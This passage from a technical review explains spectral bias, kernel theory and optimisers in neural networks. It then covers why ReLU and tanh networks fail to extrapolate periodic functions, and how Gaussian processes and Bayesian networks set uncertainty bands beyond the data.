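Fourier features change the kernel by changing the input. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, replace an input v with pairs aⱼ cos(2πbⱼv) and aⱼ sin(2πbⱼv). The similarity of two inputs is then

Σⱼ aⱼ² cos(2πbⱼ(v − v′)),

which depends only on the distance between them. The network's kernel is a function of this similarity, so on an evenly spaced grid over one full period, its modes are exact waves. The frequencies bⱼ and amplitudes aⱼ determine how large the eigenvalues are at high frequencies.

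Tancik and colleagues tested this with 32 evenly spaced training points, a four-layer ReLU network and features of frequency j with amplitude 1/jᵖ. A smaller p gives the high frequencies more weight. With a large p, the high-frequency error essentially never shrank. As they lowered p, the training error fell faster, but the test error was lowest at p = 1 and rose below that. The kernel formula predicted these effects accurately for networks 1,024 units wide.

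The rise in test error comes from waves that have the same values at the training points. At 32 evenly spaced points, for example, a cosine with 2 cycles matches one with 30. Suppose the true wave has 2 cycles. A very wide trained network is equivalent to kernel regression, which, if we ignore other matching frequencies, divides the amplitude between these two in proportion to their eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², where k is the frequency, the 30-cycle wave gets only 0.4% of the amplitude. If they are equal, it gets half, and the network fits the training points perfectly but oscillates rapidly between them.

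The frequencies must therefore be high enough to fit the target but low enough to be distinguishable in the data. For problems with several inputs, Tancik and colleagues draw the frequencies at random, and the spread of the distribution matters much more than its shape. In small one-dimensional problems, they could choose the amplitudes by minimising the theory's predicted test error, and these amplitudes also worked best in real training.

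With sine activations, the starting weights also affect which frequencies the network learns quickly. A unit sin(wx + c) with a random phase contributes mainly to the eigenvalue at its own frequency, so the eigenvalues roughly follow the distribution of w. If few units start near a frequency, the network learns it slowly. This probably explains why Hong and colleagues still found spectral bias in a sine network. Its starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, so a unit matching sin(5x) would have needed a weight more than six standard deviations from the mean.

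Starting frequencies can also be too high. The initial error in a mode is the difference between the untrained network and the target, so training must remove unwanted fast waves as well as add missing ones, and it removes them slowly. Waves that happen to fit the training points add no training error, so training doesn't remove them. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained networks on eight points from a sum of two slow sines. With each added layer, the sine networks became more erratic between the points and their untrained outputs contained more high frequencies, while the ReLU networks stayed smooth. ReLU networks given unusually high starting frequencies also generalised poorly, so a smooth result depends on the untrained network being smooth as well as on spectral bias.

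### Uneven data

Most data are unevenly spaced, so the modes are not exact sine waves. Each training point adds a term to the update, so the network corrects errors faster where points are dense. A wave of a given frequency takes roughly ten times as long to fit in a region with a tenth as many points. This may have contributed to the poor fit of Jiménez's ensemble at the sparsely sampled end of its curve.

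The eigenvalues also affect how much data a mode needs. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, use a standard approximation for kernel regression, in which the share of a mode recovered from P examples is

λ/(λ + σ²/P),

where σ² is the noise variance assumed by the method. A mode with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore needs 100 times as many examples to reach the same share.

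Finding the eigenvalues on real data is usually impractical, so Lavie and Ringel calculate them for an idealised, symmetric distribution of inputs. They use these to prove a lower bound on the number of real examples that a network in the kernel regime needs to learn a given pattern, where learning is measured on the idealised inputs. The bounds correlated well with results on real datasets. They also show how the data can make a hard target trivial. The product of many inputs, each 1 or −1, is very hard to learn in general. But if the number of inputs is even and they all have the same value in every example, the product is always 1, and the network only has to learn a constant.

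*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (August 2026) studies networks whose width and then depth go to infinity. It proves that, at one particular setting of the starting weights, the kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's internal responses to two inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves. The network then learns the dataset's principal modes first, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation among its inputs.

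These modes need not have low frequencies. The paper gives an example in which the inputs are sines of a coordinate, with angular frequencies spread around a centre μ with standard deviation s. The eigenvalue at frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/(2s²)) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/(2s²)).

If μ is 0, the lowest frequencies have the largest eigenvalues, which is the usual spectral bias. With μ = 10 and s = 2, gradient descent fits frequency 10 first. Frequency 5 takes about 23 times as long, and frequency 1 about 25,000 times as long.

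Gradient descent fits low frequencies first when the network represents nearby inputs similarly, as it does when the input is a plain coordinate, but this bias is not universal. The proof assumes a fixed kernel and covers bounded, smooth activations such as tanh and sine, but not ReLU. Tests on sine networks 1,024 units wide and 1,024 layers deep confirmed the link between the kernel and the correlations.

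### Finite width and changing kernels

Real networks are far from the limits in these theorems. The convergence theorem that Basri and colleagues use requires a width that grows at least as n⁷ for n training points. For their 1,001 points, that is about 10²¹ units, and other factors raise it further, whereas their network had 4,000. The close match between their predicted and measured exponents is good evidence that the theory describes small networks well, although the theorem does not guarantee that it does. They leave open whether the theory also holds for large practical systems.

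*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* reports that departures from the infinite-width theory grow with the ratio of depth to width if the starting weights are independent random numbers. Starting each layer with an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the lengths of vectors up to a common scale, removes the largest of these departures. Basri's deepest networks had ten layers of 256 units, a ratio of only about 0.04, which may be why the theory worked for them.

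At finite width, the kernel's eigenvalues and modes change during training. The equation for a single small step still holds, but the simple exponential no longer describes the whole of training. A network can then adapt its internal features to the target and learn some frequencies faster than the starting kernel predicts. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* points out that kernel theory gives little guidance on how to modify a network of finite width, which is why Dolean analyses a matrix that the design controls directly.

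### Other optimisers

The decay rates above are for plain gradient descent. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, derive the rates for two methods that also use the curvature of the loss. Gauss-Newton divides out the eigenvalues, so the error shrinks at the same rate in every mode whose eigenvalue is above a numerical cutoff, and doesn't shrink in the rest. Levenberg-Marquardt adds a damping constant μ, so a mode with eigenvalue λ has the rate λ/(μ + λ). If two modes have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, gradient descent learns the first 100 times as fast as the second. Levenberg-Marquardt with μ = 0.01 learns them at rates of 0.99 and 0.5, a difference of about a factor of two.

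Adam sets a separate step size for each weight without accounting for how the weights interact, so Jiang and colleagues expect it to reduce the imbalance only partly. This fits the experiments in which networks trained with Adam still learned low frequencies first. The evidence of spectral bias under quasi-Newton training is harder to reconcile with their theory, but the bias may remain because those methods only estimate the curvature.

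When Jiang and colleagues fitted a sum of three sines with a small network, the errors followed the predicted rates at first. Gauss-Newton reduced the errors at all frequencies together, and lowering the damping brought Levenberg-Marquardt closer to this behavior. The advantage ended once the kernel began to change substantially.

Equalising the rates also had a drawback on other tasks. On MNIST, Levenberg-Marquardt reached its final test accuracy sooner than the usual optimisers, but that accuracy was lower. Jiang and colleagues think the method stays too close to the solution the starting kernel allows. Running it for 2,000 iterations and then switching to AdamW, a variant of Adam, raised the test accuracy to at least that of the usual optimisers.

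## Why a good fit does not continue the wave

Kernel theory explains how quickly a network fits its training points. Far from those points, the form of the output depends on the activation function, and a better fit does not change that form.

### Straight lines and flat lines

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each unit a·max(0, wx + c) has a kink at x = −c/w. To the right of the last kink, no unit switches on or off. Each unit contributes either zero or a straight line with slope aw, so the output is also a straight line. The same holds to the left of the first kink.

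Ziyin and colleagues prove this for any fixed depth and width and any number of inputs. Along any direction u, the difference between the output f(zu) and some linear function of z shrinks to zero as the distance z from the origin grows. Their proof goes layer by layer. Once the outputs of one layer are straight lines in z, the outputs of the next layer are also straight lines past that layer's last kink.

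A lemma in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a shorter argument. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear on each. A straight path that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so after finitely many exits the path stays in one region, where the network can't keep oscillating.

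For tanh, the input to each first-layer unit grows without limit along almost any direction, and the unit's output approaches 1 or −1. Later layers then receive nearly constant inputs, so the network's output approaches a constant. Both proofs use only the behaviour of the activation for large inputs, so they also cover relatives of ReLU such as Leaky ReLU and Swish. (Image models show a related drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs.)

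The theorems hold for any target and any trained weights. Since sin(x) approaches neither a straight line nor a constant, no network of these kinds can follow it indefinitely. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) reports that networks whose units also multiply their outputs approximate some non-linear targets outside the training data. With ReLU units, however, such a network becomes a polynomial far enough from the training data, and a polynomial can't follow a wave indefinitely either.

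### How soon the straight line begins

These results don't settle whether a network could follow the wave for many cycles before its last kink. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) address this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, proving that the slope along any direction approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. (This is a different group from the one behind the frequency principle.)

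In this regime, the trained network is a sum over infinitely many random units, with the smallest coefficients that fit the data. Its slope can change only at kinks, where units switch on or off. Each unit's input is wx + c, and the constant c matters less as x grows, so fewer units have yet to switch. The share of kinks more than a distance t from the origin is proportional to arctan(C/t), which is less than C/t, for some constant C. For example, if w and c start with the same Gaussian spread, about 13% of the kinks lie more than 5 units from the origin, and 1.3% lie more than 50 units from it.

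The theorem doesn't give the size of the constant, so it can't show that the slope has settled by the edge of a particular dataset. The evidence for that is experimental. Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two or four layers in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, then fitted straight lines to each network's predictions along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the data. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect straight line.

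Each line covered ten times the range parameter of the training data, so a short bend just past the edge could have gone unnoticed. If the training range contains several cycles of a wave, even a short bend could last a noticeable part of a cycle. The result is therefore stronger evidence that networks don't continue a wave for long than it is about what they do in the first fraction of a cycle past the edge.

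Xu and colleagues also found that ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions correctly when the training data covered every direction from the origin, and that tanh networks extrapolated tanh-shaped functions correctly when the training range was wide enough.

### A perfect fit to sin(x)

Suppose a ReLU network fits sin(x) perfectly from −5 to 5 and has no kinks outside that range. At x = 5, the wave has a value of −0.96 and a slope of 0.28, and the network continues from there in a straight line with the same slope.

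| Distance past x = 5 | sin(x) | Network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | −0.82 | 0.11 |
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.68 | 0.40 |
| Half a period (3.14) | 0.96 | −0.07 | 1.03 |
| One period (6.28) | −0.96 | 0.82 | 1.78 |
| Ten periods (62.8) | −0.96 | 16.86 | 17.82 |

The prediction matches the wave's value and slope exactly at the edge, but these describe only one point of the cycle. About a sixth of a cycle past the edge, the prediction is off by 0.40. Half a cycle past the edge, it is near zero while the wave is at 0.96.

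Beyond its training data, a tanh network levels off. This limits its error, but the forecast is still not useful. Over a full cycle, a flat line at the bottom of a sine wave's trough has an average error of 157% of the wave's average absolute value. The tanh network that Aguilar and colleagues trained on sin(x) had an error of 155.9%, which is consistent with levelling off near −1.

### Does spectral bias cause the failure?

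Spectral bias doesn't explain why extrapolation fails in the idealised example, because the network has already fitted the whole target. People sometimes blame it for failures of this kind because the two problems can occur together. The raw-input network in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, for example, could neither fit its training data nor extrapolate.

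Fitting the high frequencies can even make extrapolation worse. Suppose the target also has a small ripple, 0.1 sin(10x). A network that has learned only the slow wave still predicts about −0.07 half a period past the edge of the data, where the true value is now 0.93, an error of 1.00. A network that has also learned the ripple has a slope of 1.25 at the edge, because a small fast wave can be as steep as a large slow one. It predicts 2.94, an error of 2.00. The ripple might have reduced the error at a different edge, but there is no general reason for a more complete fit to give a better straight-line extrapolation.

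Experiments on physics-informed networks support the same conclusion. In *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain*, Bonfanti, Santana and colleagues (2023) used an equation whose solution is a sum of five sines. Their networks' output looked identical to the solution, and even its fourth derivative was almost indistinguishable from the true one. Networks trained on part of the range still became unreliable a short distance beyond that part.

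*Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong, 2023) provides a more direct test. Earlier researchers had suspected that high frequencies in the solution caused extrapolation failures. Fesser and colleagues trained tanh networks on four equations up to time 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. All four had essentially no error within the training period. Beyond it, two failed badly, while the network for a diffusion-reaction equation stayed very close to the true solution.

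Most of the error outside the training period was in the low frequencies, partly because those components were larger, but the networks still got the slow parts wrong. Networks with Fourier features, which make high frequencies easier to learn, did no better outside the training period and sometimes did worse. Once a network fitted its training period, more layers, more units, more data or longer training didn't help either.

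Fesser and colleagues then built solutions by adding different numbers of sine waves in space, all decaying at the same rate over time. Networks large enough to fit these solutions also extrapolated them well, even when they contained many high frequencies. The two earlier failures were on equations whose solutions have a mix of frequencies that changes over time, and the researchers propose that such changes are the main cause of failure.

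This is good evidence that high frequencies alone do not make extrapolation fail. It is weaker evidence about continuing a wave, because the sines ran along the space coordinate, which the training data covered completely. The networks had to extrapolate only in time, where the solution followed a smooth decay, e^(−t). A straight line tangent to that decay at time 0.5 would be within 18% of it at time 1.

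### What spectral bias does contribute

Spectral bias affects which function a network learns among the many that fit its data. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, work this out for wide ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer. If f₀ is the untrained network, then, apart from a straight-line adjustment to the data, the trained function g is close to the one that minimises

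∫ ρ(x) (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² dx

while passing through every training point. The second derivative measures curvature, so training adds as little curvature as it can. For a sine wave of fixed height, the squared curvature grows with the fourth power of the frequency, which makes fast waves costly.

The weighting ρ depends on the distribution of the starting weights. With certain uniform distributions, ρ is constant and the function that training adds is a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve through a set of points. "Natural" means its curvature is zero at both ends. The curvature of sin(x) at x = 5 is 0.96, so the spline has the wrong shape near the last training point, though the error is small if the points are close together.

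With Gaussian starting weights of equal spread, ρ is proportional to (1 + x²)², so curvature at x = 5 is penalized 676 times as heavily as at 0. Jin and Montúfar also show that a partly trained network resembles a smoothing spline, which balances closeness to the data against a penalty on curvature. This penalty is inversely proportional to the number of training steps. A bend near x = 5 therefore takes roughly 676 times as many steps to fit as the same bend near 0, and if training stops early, the network may fit poorly at the edge of its data.

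That matters for extrapolation because the edge determines where the straight line starts and how steep it is. A slope that is wrong by 0.1 adds an error of 0.31 half a period later. Correcting the slope would remove this extra error but leave the error of 1.03 in the idealised example. The theorem covers only the range of the data.

### Many continuations fit the same data

Even an ideal learning method can't tell from the data alone how a function continues. Aguilar and colleagues compare sin(x) with the polynomial

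x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880,

the first five terms of its Taylor series. Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than 0.007. At x = 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12, and at 3π the polynomial is near 800.

Suppose the root-mean-square difference between two candidates is ε over the training range, and the data consist of n points with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can identify the right candidate, whichever it is, with a probability above

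Φ(√n ε/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0014. With noise of 0.1 and 1,000 points, the limit is 59%, barely better than tossing a coin. Reaching 95% would take about 50,000 points. Just outside the range, at x = 4, the two differ by 0.095, and 12 readings there would be enough.

Noise-free data inside the range can separate these two candidates. But infinitely many other functions equal sin(x) from −π to π and differ from it outside, and no amount of data inside the range can rule them out.

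Aguilar and colleagues trained several methods on noiseless values of each function and compared the continuations. The tanh network followed neither function. Its error relative to the sine was 154.3% after training on the polynomial, and nearly the same after training on the sine itself. SINDy, which searches for a short formula, continued the polynomial exactly after training on it, but its error was above 9,999% after training on the sine. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, continued both functions as a sine wave, which was wrong for the polynomial. Its errors relative to the sine were 8.9% and 9.5%.

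Any method that continues a wave beyond its training data must therefore assume repetition somewhere, such as in its inputs, its activation function or its earlier training. Sine and cosine inputs, for example, turn each x into a point on a circle, and data covering one full period cover the whole circle. Every later x falls on a part of the circle that the training data already cover, so predicting it no longer requires extrapolation.

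This is consistent with the proof by Robin and colleagues that two full periods of noiseless values determine a continuous periodic function, because their result applies only when we already know that the function is periodic. The data cannot establish that.

### Representing a wave and finding its period

An oscillating activation such as Snake builds in the assumption that the function repeats. Ziyin and colleagues prove what they call a universal extrapolation theorem for Snake networks. It covers any periodic function that is smooth apart from a limited number of jumps and corners in each period. As the number of units grows, a network with one hidden layer and suitable weights approaches the function everywhere on the number line except at the jumps. If the function is continuous, the largest error over the whole line shrinks to zero. The usual universal approximation theorems cover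 only a bounded range.

The proof combines pairs of Snake units into cosines, then sums cosines at multiples of the function's frequency to form its Fourier series. 4m Snake units are enough for the first m multiples. The same argument works for sine and cosine activations.

However, the proof sets the network's weights from the known period, which training has to find from the data.

Belcak and Wattenhofer's results suggest that training is the main obstacle, because their networks were large enough to represent much better continuations than the ones they learned. The networks had 64 units, which by Ziyin's count is enough to represent 16 multiples of a base frequency. Approximating a square wave between −1 and 1 with only those frequencies leaves a mean squared error of about 0.025, while their Snake networks had errors of 0.375 or more outside the training data.

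Both local minima and flat regions in the loss make it hard to find the frequency of a sine by gradient descent. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022) point out in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent* that a longer record makes the ripples in the loss smaller but also makes the loss nearly flat everywhere except close to the right frequency. Gradient descent then has almost no slope to follow.

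Their remedy replaces the sine at sample n with

rⁿ cos(ωn),

and trains the decay factor r and the frequency ω together, as a single complex number. When the frequency is wrong, training can reduce r so that the wave fades out after a few samples. It can then adjust the frequency and bring r back towards 1. This probably works because a fading wave overlaps with only the first few cycles of the record, and over a few cycles even a fairly wrong frequency is close enough for gradient descent to correct.

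Hayes and colleagues tested the method on records of 4,096 samples containing between about 200 and 1,800 cycles. For one sine in noise, it was about as accurate as standard estimators that don't use gradient descent. With mixtures of 2, 8 and 32 sines, it did much better than an ordinary sine model, whose error barely fell during training in the runs they plotted. It became slightly less accurate as the number of sines grew, apparently because several of the model's components sometimes combined to match a single sine in the data.

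## What Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes assume outside the data

The data cannot show how a function continues outside their range, so the width of an uncertainty band there also depends on an assumption, which in Bayesian methods is the prior. Gaussian processes are the easiest case to study because their bands have an exact formula, and very wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes.

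### The posterior mean and variance

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the data are n values y with noise of variance σ². Let K be the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs, k\* the list of kernel values between a new input x\* and each training input, and I the identity matrix. The function's value at x\* then has

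mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*.

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is the prior variance at x\* minus an amount that depends on how closely x\* is related to the training inputs.

The posterior variance does not depend on the observed values y. Suppose we have one noiseless reading y₁, the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the kernel value between x\* and the location of the reading is 0.9. The posterior mean at x\* is 0.9y₁, and the posterior variance there is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 whether y₁ is 0.2 or −5.

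For any number of readings, if the kernel and noise level are fixed, the width of a Gaussian process's uncertainty band depends on the input locations and not on the measured values. If someone measures a straight line at 50 inputs between −5 and 5, and then a sine wave at the same inputs, the two bands have the same width at every x. The band also does not widen when the fit is poor. With a kernel that assumes slow variation, the mean can run between the peaks and troughs of a fast wave while the band stays as narrow as it would around a line.

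### Fitting the kernel's settings

In practice, users rarely fix the kernel completely. They choose its general form and fit a few settings, such as how quickly the relation between two inputs fades. Dive into Deep Learning's *Gaussian Process Inference* lists the equations for doing this. The usual method maximises the log probability of the observed values,

−½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C − (n/2) log 2π, where C = K + σ²I.

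The first term penalises a kernel that makes the observed values improbable, and the second penalises a kernel flexible enough to produce almost any values. The values y therefore affect the band through the settings. A line favours a kernel whose correlation fades slowly with distance, so the band stays narrow for some distance past the data, while a sine wave favours one whose correlation fades within a fraction of a cycle, so the band widens sooner. Doubling every value also doubles the width of the band if both the kernel and the noise variance scale with the data.

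This influence is limited, because a few settings apply to the whole input range and the variance formula treats them as known. The form of the kernel usually matters more. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that it determines almost all of a Gaussian process's generalisation properties, and Rasmussen and Williams (2006) write in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* that it encodes the assumptions about the function.

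### Returning to the prior

The RBF kernel (also known as the squared exponential) is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the length scale. At a distance d from a single noiseless reading, the standard deviation is s√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). This is 47% of s at half a length scale, 80% at one and 99% at two. More readings can only lower the variance, so the return to the prior takes somewhat longer past the edge of a dense dataset.

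Far from the data, the band extends 2s on either side of zero. The standard deviation of a sine wave over full cycles is 0.71 times its amplitude. If a user sets s to that value for a wave of amplitude 1, the band extends 1.41 on either side and contains the whole wave. With s = 0.3, the band contains only 41% of the wave.

A trend can take the function entirely out of the band. For example, sin(x) + 0.05x rises above the band of ±1.41 at its peak near x = 14 and stays above it past about x = 48. A wave with growing amplitude, such as x sin(x), also leaves any band of constant width.

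### Spread that grows with distance

The output of a ReLU network is a straight line past its last kink. A Bayesian ReLU network gives a distribution over such lines, so uncertainty about the slope produces uncertainty about the output that grows in proportion to the distance from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) state in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that the output variance is quadratic in this distance, so the standard deviation eventually grows linearly.

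The width of this band and the slope of the mean prediction determine whether the band contains a sine wave. Far from the data, the wave's fixed height is negligible compared with the mean prediction and the band's width. If the mean has slope m and the slope's standard deviation is u, the band contains the whole wave far from the data only if |m| is less than 2u.

The idealised network that fits sin(x) perfectly up to x = 5 has a slope of 0.28 there. Suppose that u is 0.05 and that there is no uncertainty at x = 5. Ten periods later, the band is more than 12 units wide, running from 10.6 to 23.1, but it lies entirely above the wave, which is still between −1 and 1. With u = 0.2, the band misses the wave between about 1 and 2.9 units past x = 5 and contains it from then on.

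The linear growth persists in an infinitely wide network, because the usual Gaussian weights place few kinks far from the origin. Kristiadi and colleagues instead spread infinitely many kinks evenly along the axis. Each kink at c adds a random change of slope, which contributes variance proportional to (z − c)² at a distance z from the origin. Summing over the kinks between 0 and z gives a variance proportional to z³/3. The standard deviation then grows as z^1.5, faster than any straight-line mean, so the uncertainty band eventually contains any wave of fixed height.

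### Spread that levels off or vanishes

Tanh units have bounded outputs, so the spread of a tanh network levels off, as the dropout band did on the carbon dioxide record. The spread also levels off for networks that use the error function, another S-shaped curve, which have an exact kernel formula.

Far from the data, the posterior standard deviation can level off far below the prior one, because a function that has flattened has about the same value there as at the edge of the data. In a very wide error-function network with hidden weights of unit variance and a prior standard deviation approaching 1, one noiseless reading at x = 5 reduces the standard deviation far beyond that point to 0.43. If the reading is the value of sin(x), −0.96, the prediction settles at −0.93 and the uncertainty band runs from −1.78 to −0.08, which covers just under half of the wave. Further readings can narrow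 the band but not widen it.

Networks with bell-shaped units can have a more serious problem, because the centres of the units usually cluster around the origin and every unit's output is close to zero far away. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) shows this for several such activations. The mean returns to zero, and far enough from the data the uncertainty band around it shrinks to nothing, so a sine wave is inside the band only where it crosses zero.

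### A periodic kernel

A periodic kernel builds in the assumption that the function repeats. A common form is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p)/ℓ²),

where p is the period. Two inputs a whole number of periods apart are perfectly correlated, however distant they are. If the data cover a full period well, the mean continues the pattern indefinitely and the band repeats the width it has among the data.

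| Assumption | Spread far from the data | When the band contains a sine wave of amplitude 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | Returns to the prior value s | If s is at least 0.5 and the wave has no trend |
| ReLU network | Grows in proportion to distance | Far out, if the mean's slope is below 2 standard deviations of the slope |
| ReLU kinks spread evenly without limit | Grows as distance^1.5 | Always, far enough out |
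| Tanh or error-function network | Levels off | If the level band reaches both peaks and troughs |
| Bell-shaped units near the origin | Shrinks to zero | Only near the wave's zero crossings |
| Periodic kernel | Repeats its width among the data | If the period is accurate enough |

In the table, only the periodic kernel gives a band that is both narrow and correct over a long distance, but this result depends on knowing the period.

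Suppose the true wave has amplitude 1 and the model's period is wrong by 1%. A prediction that is in phase with the wave at the end of the data will be half a cycle off 50 periods later. If the variance formula treats the period as known, the uncertainty band will still be as narrow as it was at the data. The second and third columns below show the result for a band of ±0.05. The last column shows the prediction's typical standard deviation if the model instead treats the period as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1%, and averages over it.

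| Periods past the data | Largest error in the cycle | Share of the wave inside ±0.05 | Standard deviation with an uncertain period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 59% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 10% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.40 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 2% | 0.68 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2% | 0.71 |

When the period is uncertain, the possible waves gradually drift out of phase, and the mean shrinks towards zero as their peaks and troughs cancel. After 50 periods, the standard deviation is 0.71, the same as if the data gave the wave's height but no information about its phase.

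Averaging over the period doesn't help if the wave changes over time, such as when its period drifts. A common remedy is to multiply the periodic kernel by an RBF kernel with a long length scale. Distant cycles are then less correlated, and the uncertainty band widens over that length scale even if the period is exactly right.

### Oscillating activations and bands that widen

Meronen and colleagues show that, with common priors, the uncertainty band of a Bayesian network with sine activations widens outside the data, unlike that of the periodic kernel. For a unit √2 sin(wx + b) with a random phase b, the product of the outputs at x and x′, averaged over the phase, is cos(w(x − x′)). The kernel of a very wide network with one hidden layer is the average of this cosine over the prior for w.

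If w follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, the average of cos(w(x − x′)) is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), which is the RBF kernel. Nearby inputs are correlated because the cosines are all close to 1, but at larger distances cosines of different frequencies cancel. If every unit had the same frequency, the cosines would not cancel and the kernel would repeat forever. Priors that allow only multiples of one frequency also give periodic kernels. The distribution of frequencies therefore determines whether the uncertainty band widens or repeats.

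The result probably explains why networks with sine and cosine activations had high uncertainty close to the data on the Noisy Sine benchmark. It is also consistent with the single Snake network that continued sin(x), because one trained network learns particular frequencies, while a Bayesian network averages over all frequencies that fit the data.

Meronen and colleagues prove a more general version. A Student-t prior on w allows more high frequencies than a Gaussian prior and gives the Matérn family of kernels, whose functions can be rougher than those of the RBF kernel. The match is exact for sine activations and approximate for two piecewise-linear ones, a triangle wave and a repeating version of ReLU. This result improves on the earlier *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020), whose activations behaved like Matérn kernels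 only near the origin.

The theory covers infinitely wide networks, but Meronen and colleagues found similar behavior in networks with 30 hidden units when they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a small two-class problem. On rotated images of digits, networks with ReLU and oscillating activations were about equally accurate, but only the ReLU network became overconfident as the rotation increased.

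The paper also reports better probabilistic predictions on several standard regression datasets. On an aerofoil noise dataset, the negative log predictive density (lower is better) fell from 0.51 with ReLU to 0.05 with a periodic ReLU. Part of the gain came from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty bands, and the results varied widely between data splits. The splits were random, so the test points lay among the training data and the results are weak evidence about extrapolation.

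Oscillating activations made approximate inference harder. Two methods commonly used for larger networks often misjudged the uncertainty in the phases, and Meronen and colleagues had to use many more hidden units to compensate.

### Exact inference is not enough

Correct Bayesian inference does not guarantee that a network can detect unfamiliar inputs, although researchers often test Bayesian networks on this ability as if it did. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a counterexample in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty about the function remains, even far from the data. The inference is correct, but the certainty comes entirely from the assumption that only g and h were possible.

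They then compared kernels by exact inference on points drawn from two clusters in a plane. With the RBF kernel, the standard deviation was low near the clusters and high elsewhere. This is because the RBF prior variance is the same everywhere and each data point lowers it only nearby. The formula for the posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data's density.

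This explanation does not apply to wide ReLU networks, because their prior variance changes with the input and their kernel depends on more than the distance between two inputs. In the experiment, their uncertainty did not follow the location of the data. Finite ReLU networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed a similar pattern, so infinite width was not the cause. Cosine activations gave a pattern like that of the RBF kernel, as expected from Meronen's result.

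The prior on the weights also matters when the architecture stays the same. D'Angelo and Henning tried two Gaussian priors on a one-dimensional problem, one with a variance that shrank with layer width. Both gave a good fit to the data but very different uncertainty away from it. Methods exist for choosing a weight prior that approximates a given Gaussian process, but they enforce the match only over a region specified in advance, so a user would have to anticipate where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

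Even the RBF kernel's advantage is mostly limited to problems with few input variables. On pairs of handwritten digits, RBF-like kernels were the most accurate but not the best at detecting other kinds of image. Some of these other images were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were, so no length scale could separate the two groups.

D'Angelo and Henning also compared the RBF and periodic kernels on periodic data. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared error on held-out points (0.014 against 0.029, though the ranges overlap), and the observed values were more probable under it. However, its uncertainty band no longer showed where the data were. They conclude that accurate generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

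Showing how uncertain a forecast is and marking where there is no training data conflict if one uncertainty band has to do both. If the wave continues, widening the band just to mark the absence of data would make a correct forecast less useful. A user can check an input's distance from the training data separately.

### Approximations that lose uncertainty in gaps

Approximate inference may fail to give a wide uncertainty band where exact inference would. One group reported this for gaps in the data in 2019. The same group explained it a year later in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, which proves limits on approximate inference for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

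The simplest case is Monte Carlo dropout that switches off hidden units but not inputs. The random choices for different units are independent, so the output variance at x is

Σᵢ Var(aᵢ) · max(0, wᵢx + cᵢ)² + Var(b),

where aᵢ is the output weight of unit i and b is the output constant. Each term is flat on one side of its kink and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, meaning that between two points it never exceeds the larger of its values there. If the standard deviation is 0.05 on both sides of a gap, it can be at most 0.05 inside the gap.

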